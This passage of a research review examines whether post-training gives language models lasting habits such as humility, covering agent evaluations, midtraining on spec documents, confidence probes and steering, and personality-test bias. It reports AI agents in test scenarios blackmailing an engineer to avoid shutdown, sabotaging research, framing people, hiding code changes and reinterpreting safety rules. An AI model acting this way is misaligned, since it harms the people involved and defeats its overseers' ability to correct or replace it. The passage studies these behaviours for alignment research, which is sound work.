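In this test the models were both acting as agents and writing emails, so a follow-up separated the two effects. The experimenter removed the agent setup from the system prompt and asked the models to draft the email instead of sending it. Most of the drop came from the agent setting, and a smaller part from the email format. The classifier was trained on chat responses and may be less accurate on emails, but that can't explain most of the drop, because it classified emails in both the original test and the follow-up.

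None of the models had more than about 8 billion parameters, and a character may persist better in larger ones. The characters are also mostly matters of style, and some loss of style may be appropriate outside chat, just as a sarcastic person can sensibly write a plain email to a client. Honesty about doubt should carry over, because the recipient of an agent's email needs to know about a failed search at least as much as a chat user does. The test therefore gives developers a good reason to check whether humility weakens in agents, but it doesn't show that it does.

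### Examples with reasons

Anthropic had a similar problem with its own models. In one of its fictional scenarios, an AI agent reads a company's emails, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds material it could use to blackmail him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), earlier models sometimes did blackmail him, with Claude Opus 4 doing so up to 96% of the time. The longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes this largely to a gap in training. Nearly all of the relevant training data at the time was chats without tools, which had been enough when people used the models mostly for chat.

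They first tried to fix this by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a temptation very similar to the one in the test. The model's average rate of misconduct across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and removed those instructions before training. In these transcripts, the assistant still resisted the temptation but also discussed its ethical reasons. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

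The third dataset resembled the test much less. In each example, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice in an ordinary chat, with no tools and no temptation of its own. About 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of this "difficult advice" gave the same improvement as 85 million tokens of examples closer to the test. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior, where training on near-copies of the test had not helped.

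In Anthropic's experiments, training on reasons transferred better than training on the right action alone. But the model learned those reasons from examples, so the comparison is between examples with good explanations and examples with poor ones or none. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution better, misconduct rose to 19%. Rewriting could have improved the responses in several ways, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. Response length is also worth checking here.

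Some of the good behavior depended on surface cues. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to misbehave when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model in those cases drew on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs act in dramatic stories.

More varied training seems to help. The team added unneeded tool definitions and more complicated system prompts to chat-based reinforcement learning tasks. Scores on the misconduct tests then improved somewhat faster, although the users' requests had not changed. This suggests an inexpensive experiment on humility, which would reward a model for admitting doubt in chats that also contain unused tools, then check whether it reports failed searches more often as an agent.

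Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, but a perfect score can come from a narrow fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies of the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes other kinds of misbehavior in other simulated settings, including agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript.

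### Documents that change what fine-tuning teaches

In the security-course experiment, the same insecure code taught GPT-4o different things depending on what the user had asked for. What a model learned before fine-tuning can also change what it learns from the fine-tuning data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict synthetic documents about its Model Spec, the developer's description of how the model should behave. The synthetic documents read like ordinary texts, not chats, and explain the intended values and the reasons for them.

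The simplest demonstration used preferences about cheese. The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One cited affordability and the other a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese. The affordability copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since the fine-tuning was the same, the documents must have caused the difference.

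For a more realistic test, the researchers trained models on documents about why an AI should accept being replaced, and fine-tuned them on single-turn conversations. They then ran the models as email agents that discover they may be replaced. The average rate of misconduct fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively. The documents may help less when there is more fine-tuning data. With enough fine-tuning on written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without them, although by then the misconduct rate was close to zero either way.

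Li and colleagues also compared explanations with rules. They started with a spec of five rules, then made one version that explained the values behind each rule and another of the same length that added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

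Baines, Bostock and colleagues reported much less encouraging results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026). They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a fair-minded charter or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments for which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure dropped to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, favored the cheapest crew over the charter's choice.

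The two versions of the model described the charter about equally well and endorsed it about equally often in conversation. An evaluator who only talked to them would not have found the difference in how they acted.

The documents also gave only limited help with rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. After fine-tuning on examples of five of the charter's clauses, the model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not trained on the charter documents. The difference was smaller for a smaller model, at 37% compared with 26%. The gains also shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. In a separate experiment with a fictional programming language, models became worse during fine-tuning at following rules that it did not demonstrate.

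Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in artificial settings, and say that leading developers may have better methods. But developers can't expect perfectly consistent fine-tuning data in practice, so the sensitivity to a few conflicting examples is worrying. For instance, if documents taught a model that it should admit doubt, a few confident wrong answers in later training might undo the effect on its behavior.

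Other laboratories also report mixed results. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during later reasoning training, with no clear improvement on more realistic chat and agent tests.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents produced no positive results for many weeks and often severely reduced capabilities. Early models could list the intended traits but did not yet reliably show them in conversation. Document training eventually helped on most tests of aligned behavior, and fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn chats helped on all of them, including two in which the model used tools. This is the best evidence from outside Anthropic that chat training can affect how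 agents behave.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These results bear on the older dispute about whether post-training changes much more than a model's style. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got a capable assistant. They proposed that post-training mainly teaches a model which formats to use, a claim known as the superficial alignment hypothesis.

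Some later work suggests the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues similarly think a model falls back on pretraining in situations its safety training doesn't cover. The email test also fits, because if post-training had taught the models a way of writing in chats, much of it should disappear outside chat.

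Other results are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Training Claude on advice given in chats changed what it did as an agent, even though the training data contained no examples in that format. In the cheese experiment, fine-tuning changed preferences about transportation and politics, which are not matters of format. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's reasoning, as Lambert argues in his textbook.

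The hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that a small amount of post-training is enough to change how a model behaves. This has held up well. LIMA used 1,000 examples, and 164 were enough to turn GLM-4.5-Air away from the charter. The second is that such changes are shallow, which looks wrong as a general claim because some of them affect behavior in very different situations. Wide generalization doesn't show that a habit will last, though, since a habit that a few examples can create may be just as easy to remove.

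### Humility or a humble tone

Few of these experiments measure epistemic habits. The midtraining and "difficult advice" experiments mostly test whether a model acts well under temptation. A model could do well on such tests, for example by refusing to blackmail anyone, and still be overconfident in its claims about a lease.

Four of the open characters do include epistemic habits. The sycophantic assistant always agrees, the impulsive one jumps to conclusions, the remorseful one plays down its abilities and the "flourishing" one tells hard truths. But the classifier only recognizes how these characters write, so it would easily identify a remorseful assistant that apologized for every answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

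The character trained to tell hard truths was no more accurate overall. After the training, Llama's TruthfulQA score fell from 45.9% to 42.9% and Qwen's from 54.7% to 47.9%, while Gemma's barely changed. The character might still have been more open about its mistakes, since the benchmark measures which answers a model favors and not whether it expresses doubt, but nobody has reported the character's calibration.

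In work at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues taught models about Claude's constitution through either documents or chats with the same content. The models trained on documents recalled the facts better and hallucinated less. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents, and learns from chats how the assistant uses what it knows. If the assistant in the training chats states facts that are new to the model, the model may learn that the assistant makes things up. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, fine-tuning on accurate answers could make a model less honest when the answers go beyond what it knows.

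In one Google DeepMind test, a warmer tone didn't make a model more likely to confirm delusions. The model played a therapist while another model played a client with escalating delusions. Fine-tuning on chats made the therapist much less likely to confirm the delusions. The team suspected that responses opening with emotional reassurance would encourage agreement, so they removed such examples and trained the model again. It offered reassurance less often (20% of the time instead of 26%), but it was about as likely to confirm a delusion as before.

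The same team also tried to train an epistemic habit directly, by teaching the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. The model learned to ask but not to recognize when it was unsure. Although each training example was reasonable on its own, so many ended in a request for clarification that the model began to ask for it every time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

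## Activation directions for traits and for confidence

Google DeepMind could easily spot that its model asked for clarification whether or not it was unsure, but a milder version of that failure would be hard to detect from its outputs alone. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If these contain a signal of doubt, researchers can change it and see whether the model hedges more or declines to answer.

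There is good evidence that language models have activation directions for traits and for confidence, and decent evidence that these directions affect what models say and do. There is hardly any evidence on whether post-training made the link between these directions and behavior general enough to hold for a question about a lease as well as a medical question.

### Finding and using a direction

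At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers. To find the direction for a trait, researchers collect examples in which the model shows the trait and examples in which it doesn't, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{with trait}}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{without trait}})$$

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers per token, and they averaged (5, 2) when it hedged and (1, 2) when it didn't. The direction for hedging would be the difference, (4, 0). To read the trait in a new text, researchers measure how far the activations lie along this direction. An activation of (4, 7) would count as close to hedging because its first number is near 5 and the second number doesn't affect the measurement. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the direction while it runs, replacing the activation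 $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction. A positive $\alpha$ should produce more of the trait and a negative one less.

The subtraction picks up every difference between the two groups, including unintended ones. If the model hedged mostly on questions about obscure people, the direction would partly represent obscurity. Careful experiments therefore hold other things fixed, as Nadaf did by pairing the same response with two descriptions of the speaker. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared activations on the same question under prompts that led the model to state high or low confidence. That controls for the topic, but the direction may reflect how sure the model was told to sound.

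Researchers often use the term "persona vectors" for activation directions that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Developers can use them to monitor fine-tuning. If a model's activations on neutral prompts move along the sycophancy direction, the model may have become more sycophantic, even if no one has tested for that yet. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues saw this kind of shift towards dishonesty and overconfidence after training on false answers. Developers can try to prevent such a shift by removing the direction during training, but when Nadaf removed the persona subspace, the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in the training data.

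Confidence is harder to monitor with an activation direction than sycophancy is, because it should be high on some questions and low on others. Researchers have to check whether the model's activation along that direction differs between right and wrong answers, as well as whether it has shifted overall.

### Signals of likely error

Miao and Ungar asked models each question 50 times and recorded how often the models were right. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B before post-training, the best probe explained about 55% of the variation in accuracy on held-out questions. The prompts did not mention confidence. So a model's activations can contain fairly good information about its likely errors before anyone trains it to express doubt.

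A second probe explained up to 85% of the variation in the confidence the model stated when asked. The directions for accuracy and stated confidence were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence honestly but doesn't use it.

That conclusion fits the results, but the similarity figure is weak evidence for it. Calculating the directions by subtracting averages instead raised the similarity to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and lowered it to −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. The similarity therefore depends on both the method and the prompt, which is a reason to doubt that the model has one fixed way of turning information about its errors into a stated confidence.

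A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, experimenters have to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found several places in the text where probes could predict correctness and stated confidence from the activations, but steering had no effect on the model's confidence rating.

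### A direction for sounding unsure

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction that controls how much doubt a model expresses. They had another model score how unsure each answer would sound to a listener. They then took the average activations on the questions with the most hedged answers and subtracted the average on the questions with the least hedged answers. Adding this direction made three models of 7–8 billion parameters sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound more sure.

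The direction was similar across three sets of factual questions, and a direction taken from TriviaQA worked on the other two. This is evidence that the direction isn't specific to one dataset. But all three sets consist of short questions with short answers, so the results don't show whether the same direction controls hedging in a long legal explanation.

Expressed doubt was only loosely related to the models' actual uncertainty. To measure that uncertainty, Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how spread out the answers were across the groups. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average correlation between this spread and expressed doubt was 0.34. Many of its hallucinations were answers that varied a lot between samples but sounded sure each time.

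They then steered the models so that expressed doubt matched the spread more closely. The share of Llama's responses that were confident hallucinations fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. Refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, while correct answers fell only from 48.5% to 46.4%, so the model mostly withheld wrong answers. However, the direction only changed how unsure the model sounded, and the separate estimate of spread determined when it should sound unsure.

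Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested whether the same internal features affect different ways of expressing doubt. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in one of three boxes. The model can be certain where the pencil is if the story rules out two boxes, but should express doubt if it rules out only one. When doubt was called for, the model was wrongly certain 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

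Like Wang and colleagues in their work on the "toxic persona", they used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into features. They picked 20 features that were more active when the model correctly expressed doubt and that pushed it towards words such as "might". Boosting these features to at least two and a half times their normal strength made the model express doubt in 32 of the 34 cases where it had wrongly sounded certain. Suppressing them in cases the model had handled correctly cut the rate at which it expressed doubt from 99% to zero. Changing randomly chosen features made no difference.

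The same 20 features affected other outputs much less evenly. Boosting them turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know", although the researchers had chosen the features for their effect on words like "might". But the boost lowered only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings below 5. The model had given the rating "5" an average probability of 0.95, and the boost was too weak to overcome that.

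This supports the earlier suggestion that confidence training can fail to transfer between tasks even when the tasks share a signal.

Mazzaccara and colleagues also found that suppressing the 20 features most associated with certainty left the model's confident answers unchanged. They infer that this model is certain by default and expresses doubt only when a few features trigger it. If larger models work the same way, training in humility would need to activate those features in more of the situations that call for doubt.

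However, in these repairs the researchers boosted the features only on answers they already knew to be overconfident. The repairs therefore don't show whether boosting would also reduce justified certainty, and a developer would need another way to detect errors in order to boost the features only on overconfident answers.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Declining to answer matters more than choosing a cautious word. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* studied the decision to decline in several ways, and is the source of the first section's finding that steering Gemma 3 27B towards low confidence makes it decline more often.

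Models first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to decline. The researchers calibrated the probabilities each model gave the options and used them to measure its confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time, and its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as question difficulty, topic or how easily a search could find relevant information.

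GPT-4o was not much more accurate when it could decline to answer. It got 63.7% of questions right when it had to answer them all, and 69.1% of those it chose to answer.

The researchers built the steering direction from 50 of Gemma's correct answers. In half, the model gave its answer a much higher probability than the option to decline, and in the other half the two probabilities were close. They used only correct answers so that the direction wouldn't just reflect the difference between success and failure. Gemma declined 28.2% of the time without steering, and steering towards low confidence changed that rate more than steering towards high confidence did.

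This is strong evidence that the direction affects whether Gemma answers, but weaker evidence that it represents doubt about the answer. The researchers chose the examples partly by how close the model was to declining, so the direction could represent a general inclination to decline, which might also come from caution or from the warning in the prompt.

Gemma got 59.2% of the questions it answered right under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 53.7% under the strongest push towards high confidence. From these figures, about half of the answers it withheld under the first push but gave under the second were right.

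The researchers also estimate that 67% of steering's effect came from a shift in probability from declining to answering, and 26% from a change in how much confidence the model required. But in this setup the model declines exactly when declining has the highest probability, so the shift is nearly the same thing as the decision itself. It's therefore unsurprising that it accounts for most of the effect.

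In a further test, researchers told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. Both the threshold and the model's original confidence affected its decisions, but not in the proportions the instruction implied. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%.

Gemma almost ignored the wording of this instruction that worked for GPT-4o, and declined less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one with the strongest effect. With that wording, Gemma's decisions did depend on its confidence. So whether a model acts on its confidence signal can depend on how the request is worded, which is evidence against a general disposition, at least in this model.

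### Commitment and correctness

The study's lead author went on to examine what stated confidence measures. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and chose whether to send it to a user or reply "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it gave the rating.

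Across eight models and several datasets, prompts and rating formats, the ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The average difference in AUC was 0.16. Confidence measured from the probabilities of the options showed no such difference on average.

A difference like this can arise even if the ratings are honest. The model from the first section gives 80% confidence on the easy half of the questions and 40% on the hard half, and is right at those rates. Its confidence predicts correctness with an AUC of about 0.71. If it sends only the answers with confidence above 50%, its confidence predicts that decision perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The difference is 0.29, even though the model is calibrated and acts sensibly on its confidence.

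Kumaran addresses this problem by removing from the ratings whatever the option probabilities could predict. If the remainder were extra information about correctness, it should help predict which answers were right. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder of the verbal ratings predicted the later decision (median AUC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). So these ratings seem to include a readiness to stand by an answer that is largely unrelated to whether the answer is right.

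The test assumes that the option probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether its answer is correct. That is reasonable for those four models, whose probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than their ratings did. The assumption is less safe for reasoning models, whose ratings did better than their probabilities in four of seven comparisons.

The same pattern appeared inside Gemma 4 31B. Right after the model answered, before the prompt asked for a decision, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.94 but the answer's correctness with an AUC of only 0.66. Kumaran also isolated the part of the stated-confidence direction that did not overlap with the direction for option probabilities. Steering along that part changed how often the model withheld its answer, mainly when steering towards low confidence.

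These results support a causal link between stated confidence and behavior, but they make the link less reassuring, because a model could act consistently on its stated doubts and still withhold many right answers while sending wrong ones. The models' decisions were related to correctness, since they withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination of model and dataset. But consistency between a model's stated confidence and its behavior is weak evidence that either one tracks its errors.

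### Circuits that inflate stated confidence

A circuit is a set of connected components in a model that together produce a behavior. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit behind overconfident ratings in two 3-billion-parameter models. The models answered a question, then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one in the conversation and asked for the rating again. They selected the cases where confidence fell sharply and traced the components responsible for the drop.

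A small group of components in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, eight of the ten most important components on one dataset were also in the top ten on the other two. The mechanism therefore seems fairly general across factual questions, but the tendency it produces is to sound confident.

In a control experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the model's original answer with a different wrong answer of the same type lowered its confidence nearly as much as replacing it with the correct one, and the same ten components were most important. So in these cases the model was more confident in its own answer than in a replacement, whether or not the replacement was true. But the researchers had selected these cases because the correct answer lowered confidence. In the cases where it raised confidence, none of the ten most important components were the same.

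Steering these components away from overconfidence greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama 3.2 3B's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.570 to 0.063 at a moderate steering strength and to 0.020 at a slightly higher one. But the Brier score, which also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was better at the moderate strength (0.146) than at the higher one (0.161). The stronger steering seems to have brought the model's confidence closer to its average accuracy while removing some of the differences in confidence between answers. A standard statistical correction of the confidence ratings, which leaves the model unchanged, achieved an ECE of 0.008.

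Zhao and colleagues present the improvement mainly as evidence that the circuit causes overconfidence. It is good evidence for that, but it doesn't show that the circuit contains information about which answers are wrong.

### From steering to ordinary operation

Steering can show that adding a direction changes a model's behavior, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce the behavior. For example, adding a vector that directly raises the probability of the word "might" would make the model hedge more, even if the vector had nothing to do with how the model normally produces hedges. Strong steering can also move activations well outside their usual range, where the model may behave in ways it otherwise never would.

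Removing a signal is a better test of whether the model depends on it. When Mazzaccara and colleagues suppressed 20 features, the model stopped expressing doubt in stories where it normally would, which is evidence that it had been using those features. Suppressing random features left the results unchanged, which is important because removal can also damage other processes.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* describes the most thorough set of checks. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions and steered its activations at the line break right after its answer, before the point where it must give a confidence rating. Steering there changed the later rating, so the model seems to compute its confidence in an answer before it has to report it.

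The researchers then swapped activations between questions. When they replaced the activations at the line break in a question with a high confidence rating with those from a question with a low one, the high rating fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar ratings affected confidence much less. The model had produced these activations itself, and they found that the changes were no larger than the ordinary differences between questions.

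Replacing the activations at the line break with an average partly disrupted the ratings. In a shortened prompt, blocking the model from using that position when it gave a rating changed up to about 21% of ratings, compared with roughly 10% when the researchers blocked a neighboring position. Both effects were partial, so the model probably has other ways to produce the same rating.

Together, these tests are good evidence that Gemma uses an internal confidence signal in ordinary operation when someone asks it for a rating. The researchers found similar results for Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some exceptions, for a reasoning model. But they work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, and the tests cover only one response to one kind of request. Researchers could make a similar swap in an agent whose search has just failed, to see whether a signal of doubt affects its report to the user.

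### Comparing models before and after post-training

Most of these experiments used models that had already been post-trained, so they can't show what post-training contributed. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback made stated overconfidence worse, and suggest comparing versions of a model from before and after each training stage. Kumaran suggests that post-training may reward signals that control caution and style without requiring them to track correctness, but the experiments don't test this.

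In a partial comparison, Miao and Ungar took directions for stated confidence from base models and used them to steer the post-trained versions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average stated confidence was 87.8% without steering, and ranged from 11.4% to 95.8% as they varied the direction's strength. Qwen2.5-7B Instruct responded similarly. At least part of this direction therefore formed during pretraining and survived post-training.

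This makes it less likely that post-training created the models' way of representing stated confidence. Post-training could still have connected an existing signal to new behavior, such as declining to answer. Finding the same direction before and after post-training doesn't rule this out, because the direction's effects could have changed.

A fuller comparison would test several versions of one model, from the base model to the end of reinforcement learning. For each version, researchers would measure how well the activations separate right answers from wrong ones, and how much the model's ratings, hedging and refusals change when they swap its confidence signal between questions. They would need to repeat both measurements on subjects and formats outside the training data. Base models follow instructions poorly, so their ratings are hard to compare with an assistant's, but a swap compares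 each model with itself.

If the separation improved, the model would have gained information about its errors. If only the effect of the swap grew, and only in the format used for training, the model would have learned to express an existing signal in that format. If the effect also grew for refusals and failed searches that the training didn't cover, that would be direct evidence of a more general link. Researchers would also need a control model with the same amount of post-training but no reward for accurate confidence.

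The three models from Damani and colleagues' calibration experiment would be a good place to start. The model rewarded for accurate confidence had the highest AUC on new subjects, but no one has yet reported whether it is better than the other two at detecting its errors or only at reporting them.

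## What personality tests of language models measure

Researchers can examine activations only if they have access to a model's internals, and most leading assistants are closed. An easier way to look for a disposition is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, gave models several of these, including a scale for actively open-minded thinking. From that scale and three other tests, they concluded that advanced models have a stronger preference for rational thinking than people do.

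They also found that, on one of the questionnaires, models scored higher than people on preferring rational thought, and all except GPT-4 also scored higher on preferring intuition. The two results are compatible, since a person could enjoy both, but a model that tends to agree with any statement would get the same scores. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that its effect in human surveys is around 10%.

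A high score on a personality test can come from how a model uses the answer scale. Even if the model responds to what the statements mean, the score measures only how it describes itself, which may have little to do with how it behaves.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

Suppose an open-mindedness questionnaire asks respondents to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement is "People should look for evidence against their own beliefs". Another, "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", is reverse-worded, meaning that agreement suggests a closed mind. An open-minded respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent that merely favors high numbers agrees with both.

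Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this as a measurement model. Let $\theta$ be the respondent's trait, $b$ its bias towards one end of the scale, and $m$ the midpoint, which is 3 here. Apart from random noise, the average answers to forward and reverse items are

$$F = \theta + b, \qquad R = 2m - \theta + b.$$

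The trait raises one average and lowers the other, while the bias moves both in the same direction. Solving for the two unknowns gives

$$\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m.$$

A model that averages 4 on both forward and reverse items has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. If it instead averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items, it has a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0.

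Researchers usually score a questionnaire by flipping the answers to reverse items, so that 4 becomes 2, and then averaging everything. A model that answers 4 to everything would score 4 on a questionnaire with only forward items, 3.6 on one with eight forward and two reverse items, 3 on a balanced one, and 2 on one with only reverse items. Whether the model looks open-minded or closed-minded therefore depends on the mix of forward and reverse items the researcher chose.

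The same reasoning shows what drives the differences within a group of respondents. The constant $2m$ doesn't affect a covariance, so

$$\text{Cov}(F, R) = \text{Cov}(\theta + b,\; -\theta + b) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2.$$

The middle expression expands into four terms. The trait paired with its own negative contributes minus the trait variance, $-\sigma_\theta^2$, the bias paired with itself contributes the bias variance, $\sigma_b^2$, and the two mixed terms cancel. Noise doesn't affect the result as long as it is independent across items.

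If three respondents have no bias and traits of 2, 3 and 4, their forward averages are 2, 3 and 4 and their reverse averages are 4, 3 and 2, a perfect negative correlation. If they all have a trait of 3 but biases of −1, 0 and 1, both sets of averages are 2, 3 and 4, a perfect positive correlation. When trait and bias are independent, a correlation of $\rho$ between forward and reverse averages means that bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the systematic variation between respondents.

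### Results for 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 post-trained models, 46 of them open and 10 proprietary, and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people. The questionnaire measures the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-worded.

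The correlation between forward and reverse averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people, depending on the trait, and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. By the formula above, bias explains 81–90% of the variation between models but only 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models answered every item with the same number, but leaving them out only lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74.

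The bias weakens in more capable models but doesn't disappear. Among the open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, larger ones were slightly less biased, though not significantly so on any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias was about the same as a person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice a person's on openness and extraversion.

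The headline percentages mainly describe open models, half of which are quite small by current standards. The ten proprietary models are too few for a reliable separate estimate, and their correlations were positive but weaker. We can therefore be fairly confident that bias still distorts the scores of the most capable assistants, but not that it explains 80% or more of the differences between them.

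Sycophancy doesn't readily explain the bias, because some models lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Each model's bias is also fairly stable, especially across items from the same questionnaire. It is in a sense a lasting property of the model, but it reflects how the model uses the answer scale, not open-mindedness or any other trait the items describe.

### Bias in behavioral tasks

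Tests that ask a model to make choices can still have this problem. In a typical test of risk preference, the model chooses between a safe option and a gamble, labeled A and B. If the gamble is always B, a model that tends to pick B will appear to prefer risk. To separate a preference for risk from a tendency to pick B, the experimenter has to make A the gamble in some of the questions.

Meyer and colleagues extended their analysis to 29 instruments (scales or tasks that each measure one trait), adding 24 that measure risk preference. Across instruments, they compared the share of reverse items with how closely a respondent's answers to different items agreed after the usual flipping of reverse items. The correlation was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

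Instruments with few or no reverse items looked very reliable in models. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, alpha fell to about zero, and on one behavioral task it was −0.52. Changing how the items were presented and the answers collected made little difference.

There is much less evidence for behavioral tasks than for questionnaires, since only three of the 29 instruments were tasks. In one of the three, the order of the options also depended on whether the problem involved gains or losses, so a real difference in how a model treats losses could look like a bias towards one position. Still, the basic objection applies to any test with fixed labels, including one where a model chooses between answering and declining.

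Confidence ratings are less vulnerable because researchers can check them against correct answers. Adding the same amount to every rating may worsen a model's ECE but won't change its AUC.

### Differences between models and changes within one

Training may be able to change a model's epistemic behavior even though models differ little in their traits on these tests. If post-training had made every model more open-minded by the same amount, the differences between them would have stayed the same. Meyer and colleagues tested only models that had already been through post-training, so they couldn't measure what post-training changed.

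To detect a change, researchers would test the same model before and after training. Suppose it averages 4 on both forward and reverse items before training, then 5 on forward items and 3 on reverse items afterward. Its trait score has risen from 3 to 4 while its bias has stayed at 1, and a large bias would not have hidden that change.

Models also differ in ways that response bias can't explain. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or concrete each word is. They separated the variation in the ratings into what the models had in common, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, its particular response to each word, and noise. The particular responses explained 16.9% of the variation on average. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings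 on the other scales than from other models' unusual ratings.

The two studies, both co-written by Wulff, are reasonably consistent. The lack of clear personality profiles may be partly due to questionnaires designed for people, with items like "I like to go to parties". But nobody has yet shown that a model's distinctive word ratings predict anything about how it handles evidence.

### Consistent self-descriptions

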